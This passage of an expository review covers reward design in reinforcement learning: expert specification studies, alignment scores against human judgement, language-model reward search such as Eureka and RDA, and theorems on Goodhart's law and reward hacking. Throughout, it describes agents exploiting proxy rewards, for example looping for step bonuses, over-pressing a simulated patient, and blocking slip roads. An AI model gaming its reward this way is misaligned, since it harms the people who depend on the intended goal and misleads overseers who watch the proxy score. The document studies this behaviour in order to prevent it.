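| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the algorithm maximises their sum. A rough calculation shows how staying at the water can earn more when the food is nine steps away. On an average round trip, the agent walks for about 6 steps at 0.3 points before it either arrives or gets thirsty, eats for about 4 steps at 1 point, and walks back thirsty for about 6 steps at −1, for a total of about −0.2. Over the same 16 steps, an agent that stays at the water is thirsty perhaps a tenth of the time and earns about 2.7 points. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

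Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, that is, adjusting a reward until it suits one algorithm at the expense of others. They trained agents on each of 5,196 candidate rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau-b of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gave 0.11. When they switched algorithms, using a smaller set of 107 rewards, the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

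The same reward can lead to very different behaviour depending on the discount factor, γ. One reward gives 0.1 points when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and subtracts 1 point in every other situation. Agents trained on it with a γ of 0.8 spent at least 86,000 training steps without hunger on average, compared with at most about 20,000 for a γ of 0.99.

By the study's generous measure, 15 of the 22 experts who could be tested for overfitting showed it. An expert counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the expert had used. The scores also add up performance over all of training, so a reward can score lower because agents learn slowly from it, even if they eventually learn the right behaviour. The low rank correlations are better evidence that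 a reward's success depends on the algorithm, though they come from a single simulated world.

If experts specify rewards badly, one would expect beginners to do worse. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Some watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks or a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then specified what would make the machine behave that way, once by listing facts that should be true at the end (a "goal") and once by filling in a table of points. Others saw a goal or a table of points and chose which of three videos matched it.

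| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour in a video | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| The same, with videos that show when facts stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specify one task, giving points for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

The participants specified rewards about as well as goals, and did better with rewards in the first test. Many had listed facts that were true for only part of the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it puts down before the end. Including such a fact is a mistake in a goal but can be harmless in a reward. Participants still preferred goals. In the first test, 87% found goals easier to specify, and writing rewards took nearly twice as long and felt like more work.

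These results conflict with the experts' failures less than they seem to. The beginners had to reproduce one behaviour in one setting with no randomness, whereas the experts' rewards had to work in 12 arrangements where thirst occurred at random. Rani and colleagues also say that their agents could not get stuck in loops, so it would have been hard to write a reward that made drinking for ever the best choice. They describe their findings as preliminary. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can understand a table of points, but it doesn't show that they can predict what an optimiser will do with one in a more complicated world. Even in these simple tasks, a third to a half of their rewards were wrong.

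Booth and colleagues think their results support inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal rather than as the goal itself.

### Scoring a reward against human judgement

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests a reward on one pair of drives. Muslimani and colleagues extend this to many pairs with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. A trajectory is the record of one run. The person says which of two runs is better, or that they are equally good, for a number of pairs. The designer adds up the rewards for the same runs and computes Kendall's tau-b:

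σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs tied under the reward only.
- Y₀ is the number tied for the person only.

Take the reward of 1 point per kilometre again, with two possible penalties for a crash, and four drives that a person has ranked from best to worst:

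| Drive | Person's rank | Return if a crash costs 100 | Return if a crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km, no crash | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Parked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 km, then a crash | 3 | 100 | −800 |
| 20 km, then a crash | 4 | −80 | −980 |

Four drives make six pairs. With a penalty of 100, the reward ranks five pairs in the same order as the person but puts the long drive with a crash above the parked car. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a penalty of exactly 200, these two drives tie, and the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. With a penalty of 1,000, the reward ranks all six pairs in the same order as the person, and the coefficient is 1.

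However, the reward with the penalty of 1,000 still favours any car that drives more than 1,000 kilometres between crashes. The four drives can't show this because the outcome of each is certain, so Muslimani and colleagues let people rank gambles as well. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of completing the 200-kilometre trip safely and a 10% chance of crashing at the end. Its expected return is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 800 = 100, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. If the person ranks it just below the parked car, the reward and the person agree on nine of the ten pairs and the coefficient falls to 0.8. A coefficient of 1 means only that they agree on the pairs included in the comparison.

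Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does potential-based shaping in endless tasks, if all the runs share the same distribution of starting states. Computing the coefficient requires no training, so a designer can recompute it as soon as a weight changes. Tools that train a policy for every candidate reward, including those that use a language model to write the reward, take much longer to produce a result.

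Muslimani and colleagues tried the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners chose a reward that trained good policies 41% more often when they could see the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing all eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each.

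All the participants could see how their weights scored the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were very small, and the results within them varied widely. The second group's average and standard error are consistent with one reward that always worked and four that never did, in which case one more working reward would have closed much of the gap. The group that saw the coefficient reported a lower workload but adjusted their weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

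Muslimani and colleagues then handed this work to a program. Counting the pairs that agree gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they replaced the count with the average of

y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person prefers the first run and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how sharply the formula responds to a difference. If α is very large, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, and the average approaches the original coefficient. In the driving game Gran Turismo 7, rewards learned this way captured different driving styles better than rewards learned with the usual formula. As with any optimised score, a designer needs to hold some of the person's judgements back to test the result.

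## Automating the revision of the reward as well

When a program fits a reward's weights to a person's judgements, somebody still has to choose the terms. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes the entire reward as code, trains policies on it and revises the code based on the results. These systems automate the outer loop that human designers used to run.

### The designer's fitness and the learner's reward

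The search for a good reward is older than language models that can program. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. The two need not be equal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automatic methods by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, gives the problem in current notation:

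R* ∈ arg max E[F(Aₘ(R))]

- R is a candidate reward, and the maximum is over all the candidates.
- Aₘ(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces in environment m when it trains on R.
- F is the fitness, the number the designer gives that policy.
- E is an average over the luck involved in training and testing.

The best reward, R*, is the candidate whose trained policies have the highest average fitness.

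Singh and colleagues chose a reward by training an agent on every candidate and keeping the one whose agent accumulated the most fitness over its lifetime. Each candidate assigned values from a fixed list to a few facts about the agent, such as whether it was hungry and thirsty. Booth and colleagues later tested experts in a similar world.

In the greenhouse, the fitness might be the number of healthy plants after 30 days. A reward based only on that number comes too late to guide a computer that discounts future rewards steeply. A reward for each day's growth may produce a much better crop, even though the grower doesn't care about daily growth for its own sake.

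If the fitness can be written as an expected return, a perfect optimiser that trains on it directly finds the policy with the highest fitness, so no substitute reward can do better. Substitutes are useful because real learners discount steeply, plan only a short way ahead or run out of training time. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the choice of an internal reward as part of designing a limited agent.

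Someone still has to specify the fitness. Bratman, Singh and colleagues call it the "objective reward function" in *Strong Mitigation*. If the grower's formula counts healthy plants but not fuel, the search will accept a reward that leads the agent to burn any amount of fuel to save one more plant. The specification problem has therefore moved from the reward to the fitness. It may be easier there, because no agent has to learn from the fitness step by step, so a simple count at the end is enough. But because the search selects rewards by their fitness, the selected reward still needs a test that the search did not use.

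### One round of Eureka

Trying every candidate is practical when a reward is a short table of numbers, but not when it is a program with many terms. Researchers first used evolutionary search and methods that follow the gradient of the fitness. In 2023, a system called Eureka instead used a language model, because it can generate plausible rewards from the start using the task description and the simulator's code.

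*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button:

1. The language model writes eight reward functions in Python.
2. The system checks that the programs work. All eight pass.
3. It trains one policy on each reward, for a million simulated steps.
4. It measures how often each policy completes the task. The best succeeds 89% of the time and the worst 0%.
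5. It keeps the reward that produced the best policy and discards the other seven.
6. It shows the language model how the parts of that reward, such as those for reaching and pressing, changed during training, and the model writes a revised version.

The same model generated all eight rewards from the same task description. Some of the spread in results may be chance variation in training, since only one policy was trained on each reward, but a designer who had asked for a single reward could have received the one that scored 0%.

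### What goes wrong in the generated code

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of these rewards are so bad. In one of their tasks, DoorKey, an agent on a grid must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained agents with every combination of five rewards from a language model and five random seeds. The choice of reward mattered far more than luck in training, accounting for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%).

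They found two common faults. The first, which they call reward flooding, is a small reward at every step that adds up to more than the reward for completing the task. One generated reward function gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of runs. People make the same mistake, as with the robot that stepped backwards and forwards in front of a door. The second fault is misunderstanding the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

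Wang and colleagues then had the language model revise its rewards after short training runs. An automatic rule warned it of possible reward hacking whenever the average return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. They also tested versions with less feedback, on DoorKey and on a second task called KeyCorridor:

| Reward | Success on DoorKey | Success on KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own, without shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
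| Written by the model in one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised after seeing only the results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with the results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the results, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 100% | 29.2% |

On KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came from the list of common faults, and seeing the results was not enough by itself. The further gain from the warnings could be due to chance, since each condition had ten seeds.

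In a stricter comparison, the model received the list and a full description of the simulator before its first attempt, and first attempts were much better. Across three language models and two tasks, revision then changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the apparent benefit of revision therefore came from better instructions, which the designer could have supplied at the start.

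The warnings also did harm in tasks where their definition of success did not apply. Simulated running and hopping have no finish line, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even though a good runner's return was in the thousands. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking after every round, and the language model responded by removing terms that had been helping. A hopping robot ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for one that trained for the same total number of episodes on the simulator's own reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is rising. This stopped the false alarms, but revision was still not worthwhile for the hopper.

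### Specifying a reward without running it

Training policies to test a reward is resource-intensive, and in medicine or public health it may be unsafe without a good simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that needs no trial runs.

Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the problem and agree on a few measurable features and a likely range for each. For a pandemic, these might include the number of critical cases and the severity of the lockdown. The program then generates outcomes by drawing a random total for each feature, asks which of two outcomes is better, and looks for weights consistent with the answers.

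Suppose the reward is −aC − bL, where C is critical cases in hundreds and L is weeks of lockdown. If a person prefers 200 cases with 10 weeks of lockdown to 500 cases with 4 weeks, then −2a − 10b is greater than −5a − 4b, so a must be more than 2b. If they also prefer 300 cases with 4 weeks to 200 cases with 10 weeks, a must be less than 6b. After these two answers, a hundred critical cases must count as much as between two and six weeks of lockdown. EARS speeds this up by choosing pairs whose ranking depends most on which of the remaining possible weights are correct. It also lets the options in each pair differ in only two features, so that they are easier to compare.

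Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. For each task, they treated two existing rewards as the hidden truth and measured agreement with them using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is full agreement. They compared EARS with simply asking a language model to write the reward.

Detailed instructions often failed to help the model that wrote rewards directly. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, it averaged 0.16 with no description of the objective, 0.27 with a description like one a careful person might write, and 0.21 with a highly detailed one that another model had written from the hidden reward's code. These averages come from only three runs each and have large errors, but none is close to 1. When the hidden reward was the average speed of traffic, the same three conditions gave 0.67, 0.94 and 1.00.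 A model can evidently turn a simple goal into code, but it has trouble with the weights in a trade-off.

In another test, a language model read the description and answered EARS's questions about pairs of outcomes:

| Hidden reward | Written directly, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Written directly, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risks first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
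| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdown: strict and steady | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did not solve every problem. On the traffic problem with a trade-off between speed and safe distances, it did worse than writing the reward directly when both methods used the realistic description, and both scored about 0.2 with the detailed one.

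Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried answers computed from the hidden reward. They got these answers by fitting a formula to the same 500 runs on which they later measured agreement, which makes that test easier than a real one. Neither test used answers from people. Some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge them sensibly.

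### Letting a model watch the policy

Eureka gives its language model numbers, such as the success rate and the size of each reward term. But a robot that throws a parcel to its destination can have the same success rate as one that pushes it there gently. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RDA, a system that shows the trained policies' behaviour to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

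RDA splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, the model uses recordings of every policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score in words. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

In one run, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid leaned on the package with its body instead of using its hands. The model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package 0.5 and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so that movement was rewarded only when both hands were in contact. With only one hand on the package, the smaller value is 0, while the average could still be 0.5.

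On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA succeeded in 90% of runs and Eureka in 87%, with instruction-following scores of 0.95 and 0.87. On four harder tasks with a humanoid body, RDA scored 0.70 for instruction following and Eureka 0.47, although RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's. The rewards that came with the humanoid simulator scored 0.25, with a success rate of 8%. In tests with parts of the system removed, watching the recordings accounted for most of the improvement in instruction following.

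GPT-4.1 scored how well policies followed instructions, and GPT-5 was the judge inside RDA. Both models are from OpenAI, and no people graded the videos. If the two models make the same errors, RDA can score well by fitting its rewards to those errors, whereas Eureka had no such judge to fit its rewards to. The thrown parcel suggests that the difference between the methods is real, but human ratings are needed to confirm its size. In their formal statement of the problem, Lee and colleagues replace the fitness with a score for how well a policy follows an instruction, and assume that this score is given.

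### Which parts of the loop matter

By 2026 there were more than a dozen such systems, and their developers had tested them with different language models, simulators and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 of them into one framework, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), and compares six under the same conditions:

| System | How it searches | What ranks the policies |
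|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best reward and revises it | Written score |
| RF-Agent | Builds a tree of revisions and explores the promising branches | Written score |
| REvolve | Mixes and mutates rewards in several separate groups | Written score |
| R* | Moves terms from one reward to another and refits their numbers | Written score |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time, and can reject it before training | Nothing, but the language model sees the score |
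| RDA | Keeps the best reward and revises it and the subtasks | Vision-language model |

The written score was either the task's test for success or the reference reward, the one supplied with the simulator. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the new rewards without being given the reference reward's code. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD, which trained four. The 21 tasks came from four collections: Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects; MuJoCo, where simple bodies run, hop or swim; Assistax, where a robot helps a patient; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks and crawls.

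REvolve did best on the first three collections and RDA on the last. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD, which ran only on the first two collections, did worse, but by less than you'd expect given how much less training it used.

Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights without changing the reward's structure. The BIRD team also measured how far the generated rewards were from the reference reward, for four systems on ten Meta-World tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten. Being closer to the reference reward did not predict better policies. This fits Singh and colleagues' point that a reward can be good to learn from without resembling the one someone would use to judge the result.

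The team then switched on 30 design choices in Eureka, RDA and CARD to see which helped across nine tasks. Four clearly did:

- judging a policy at the point in training when it scored highest on its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using success at the task as the fitness
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

The choices without a clear benefit included showing the model the simulator's source code, giving it advice on writing rewards and keeping a population of 16 candidates. With 30 comparisons and 95% confidence intervals, about one useless choice might look helpful by chance, so the weakest of the four apparent benefits warrants some caution.

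Combining simple choices worked better than any existing system. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one, which they called ERA-U, beat RDA's success rate by 21 percentage points. They made ERA-S by replacing ERA-U's vision-language judge with the written score. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second.

ERA-U never uses the written score during its search. However, its designers used task success to choose between configurations, so task success was also optimised, at a level above the fitness. To check for the resulting bias, they repeated the ranking without the seven tasks they had used during development, and the order of the two systems did not change.

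### High scores and what people saw

Two of the researchers also watched 257 recordings of trained policies without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated how fully the policy had completed the task and, for most recordings, how natural the behaviour looked. Their completion ratings agreed closely with the written scores on Meta-World (rank correlation 0.78), but less closely on MuJoCo (0.57), Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26).

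The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed well about completion (0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54). On HumanoidBench, most ratings were so low that a correlation had little variation to measure. The highest-scoring policies there are better evidence. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward's standard for success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Some flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

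The training algorithm, rather than the reward, might cause a strange policy, so the team wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the reference reward as the trained ones. The reward itself therefore doesn't distinguish walking and crawling from these movements, and a search that uses it as the fitness gets no signal to correct the problem.

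A vision-language judge doesn't remove the difficulty, because it is least reliable when choosing between good policies, which it must do in the last rounds of a successful search. For poor policies, its ratings matched the written scores about as well as human ratings did. For high-scoring policies, its average error nearly doubled to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The judge also scored some recordings that didn't show the relevant part of the scene. Human reviewers noticed this, and the team rendered the recordings again.

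On Assistax, some important aspects of a policy's behaviour, such as how hard it presses on the patient, can't be seen from any angle. One policy meant to scratch a patient's itch earned more than 75% of a reference reward that includes terms for contact force. Yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which is based on human preferences, but none of the searches used that reward.

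## Why harder optimisation of a wrong reward can make results worse

A reward can match what people want across ordinary behaviour but stop matching it once a program optimises the reward. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in British monetary policy in the 1970s. People often state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exams. Marks usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge.

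Karwowski and colleagues state Goodhart's law more precisely for reinforcement learning. As optimisation of a proxy reward increases, the return on the intended objective rises up to a critical point and then falls, even though the proxy return keeps rising.

### Splitting a lesson between two aims

Suppose a tutoring program spends a share a of each lesson on exam drills and a share b on explaining the subject, so that a + b = 1. Both activities have diminishing returns. The pupil's parents want to maximise √a + √b, but the program's reward is the exam mark, √a, which depends only on the drills.

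| Share spent on drills, a | Proxy, √a | Intended value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A program that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 helps the pupil. By 0.8 the improvement is gone, and at 1.0 the pupil is much worse off than at 0.2. The exam mark rises throughout, so anyone who watches only the mark sees steady progress.

Moving time into drills adds to the intended value at a rate of 1/(2√a) and subtracts from it at a rate of 1/(2√b). The gain is larger while a is below 0.5 and the loss is larger above it, so the intended value rises and then falls. Moving the last hundredth of the lesson into drills raises the mark by 0.005 but lowers the intended value by 0.095, because the pupil loses the last of the explanation.

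The harm in this example depends on diminishing returns. If the parents wanted a + b instead, every split would be worth 1, and optimising the mark would do no harm.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same problem with any number of aims. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses up a limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value.

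The first result proved is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 3, 4, 5 and 7.1, a total of 19.1. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimum is 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy rises from 7 to 14.1, while the total drops by 5. In their own run, the total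 rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. All six possible pairs of proxy attributes end in a loss.

When an omitted attribute falls to its minimum, the result may be harmless if that minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem shows when it is not, assuming that a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. For any level of value u, however bad, complete optimisation of the proxy ends below u if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

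The proof starts with the possible states worth at least u. The condition guarantees that one of these has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by trading a little of the omitted attribute for some of an attribute in the proxy. The state with the highest proxy score overall must therefore be worth less than u. The converse also holds, so without the condition, some incomplete proxies do not guarantee this loss.

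Diminishing returns can meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. Given some technical requirements, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The tutor's damage was limited only because time spent on explanation can't go below zero. An attribute such as a community's trust may have much further to fall.

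### Why almost any wrong reward can be hacked

These results concern proxies that omit something. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies of any kind are completely safe to improve. They call two rewards hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the intended one.

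In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Counting only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

Even the safer proxy fails if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0, although the second is worth more to the owner, 1 to 0.5.

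Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof treats a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, as the coordinates of a point. The return is a weighted sum of these counts, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If these directions differ, some small step raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The set of all random policies has room for small steps in every direction, so it contains two policies at the ends of such a step.

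The result holds even if the robot may use only policies with close to the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy. But if the robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward.

The theorem is strong, but it uses a very strict definition of hackability. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever reach those policies. This includes cases where a policy achieves very good outcomes but scores badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues note that a program learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that undervalues doing so is of little concern. They also note that a hackable reward may never be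 hacked. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before using it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable when only two policies are compared, the best one under that proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee leaves out nearly all the pairs in the original theorem, but it covers the comparison that matters most to a designer who already has an acceptable policy.

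### Where the turn comes

Even when a reversal exists, training may not reach it. Karwowski and colleagues use the same visit counts to trace an optimiser's path. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. An optimiser that starts with random actions begins inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It then has to move along the face, and this change of direction can make results on the intended objective worse even as the proxy keeps improving.

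Two dimensions are enough to show how. Let the shape have a vertical wall on its right, and let the proxy rise fastest at 40 degrees above the horizontal. Suppose the intended objective rises fastest at 10 degrees below the horizontal, 50 degrees away from the proxy. The optimiser first travels along the proxy's direction and then straight up the wall. The table gives the change for each unit of distance, including a different intended objective that points straight up and is also 50 degrees away from the proxy:

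| Part of the path | Proxy | Objective 10° below horizontal | Objective straight up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wall | +1.00 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Up the wall | +0.64 | −0.17 | +1.00 |

Both objectives improve equally until the wall, so you can't tell from the results up to that point which is the real one. Beyond the wall, more training makes the first objective worse and the second better.

In general, as long as the proxy and the intended objective are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch of optimisation improves both. At each later face, the path may turn against the intended objective. After a turn, the proxy gains no more per unit of distance than before, and usually less, because the path bends further from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. The danger therefore grows as optimisation continues. If the angle between the two rewards is small, fewer faces can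 turn the path against the intended objective.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the intended objective is at most θ degrees from the proxy. Then training should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (strength of the proxy)

where the strength is the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction, or 1 in the example. For the proof, let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction. The intended objective could be as much as φ + θ from the step, and it falls if that exceeds 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. Here θ is 50 degrees, so the threshold is 0.77. The climb up the wall gains only 0.64, and training stops at the wall. If the designer were sure that θ was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and the climb would be safe.

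Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They drew an intended reward and another reward at random, blended them in varying proportions to make proxies, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Following the stopping rule prevented every one of these drops but lost 10% to 44% of the intended reward on average, depending on the type of world. The rule must stop optimisation if the return might fall for any objective within the angle, even when the return for the real objective would have risen, as it would for the objective in the last column of the table.

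The 19.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often this happens with rewards that people write, because nobody designed these proxies and the figure counts any fall, however small. The experiments are better evidence that the effect can occur without an unusual environment and that it is far from inevitable.

### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

Designers seldom know the angle between a proxy and their real goal, but they may know that the two agree in ordinary use. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their theory on such agreement in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy and the intended reward have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that this policy produces. They call a proxy hackable if optimising it fully can lead to a lower intended return than the base policy's.

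In one simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys, because under normal driving higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But when the cars are optimised for average speed, they block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway speeds up, while the drivers waiting to join never arrive. Normal driving contains almost no examples of cars parked indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation between speed and journey time did not reveal this problem.

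Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the intended return of any new policy π compared with the base policy π₀:

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)] / σ̂ − √[(1 − r²) χ²] }

- J is the average intended reward per step, and Ĵ is the average proxy reward.
- σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy.
- χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to situations and actions depart from the base policy's. To compute it, divide the new frequency of each situation and action by the old one, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

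The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the intended reward and a leftover. Under the base policy, the leftover has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r², in standardised units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the frequencies can shift that average by at most √[(1 − r²) χ²]. Any rise in the proxy beyond this amount must come from the intended reward.

Suppose a language model's answers are half poor and half good, except that one in a million is a string of nonsense. Good answers should score 1 and all others 0. The reward model, a program trained to score answers, gets this right except that it gives the nonsense 3. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so k measures how hard it optimises. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, interprets training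 on human feedback as this kind of exponential reweighting.

| k | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 95% | 2.89 | 0.05 |

Before training, the correlation between score and quality is 0.99998. Quality nearly doubles by k = 4 but falls almost to zero by k = 8. The formula guarantees a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations at k = 4 and guarantees nothing at k = 8, because χ² is very large by then.

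Laidlaw and colleagues turn the formula into a training method, which maximises

Ĵ(π) − λ √χ², with λ = σ̂ √(1 − r²)

This kind of penalty for deviating from a base policy is called regularisation. The penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker. A weaker correlation also lowers the formula's maximum guarantee, from 0.5 × √χ² when r is 0.8 to about 0.15 × √χ² when r is 0.3.

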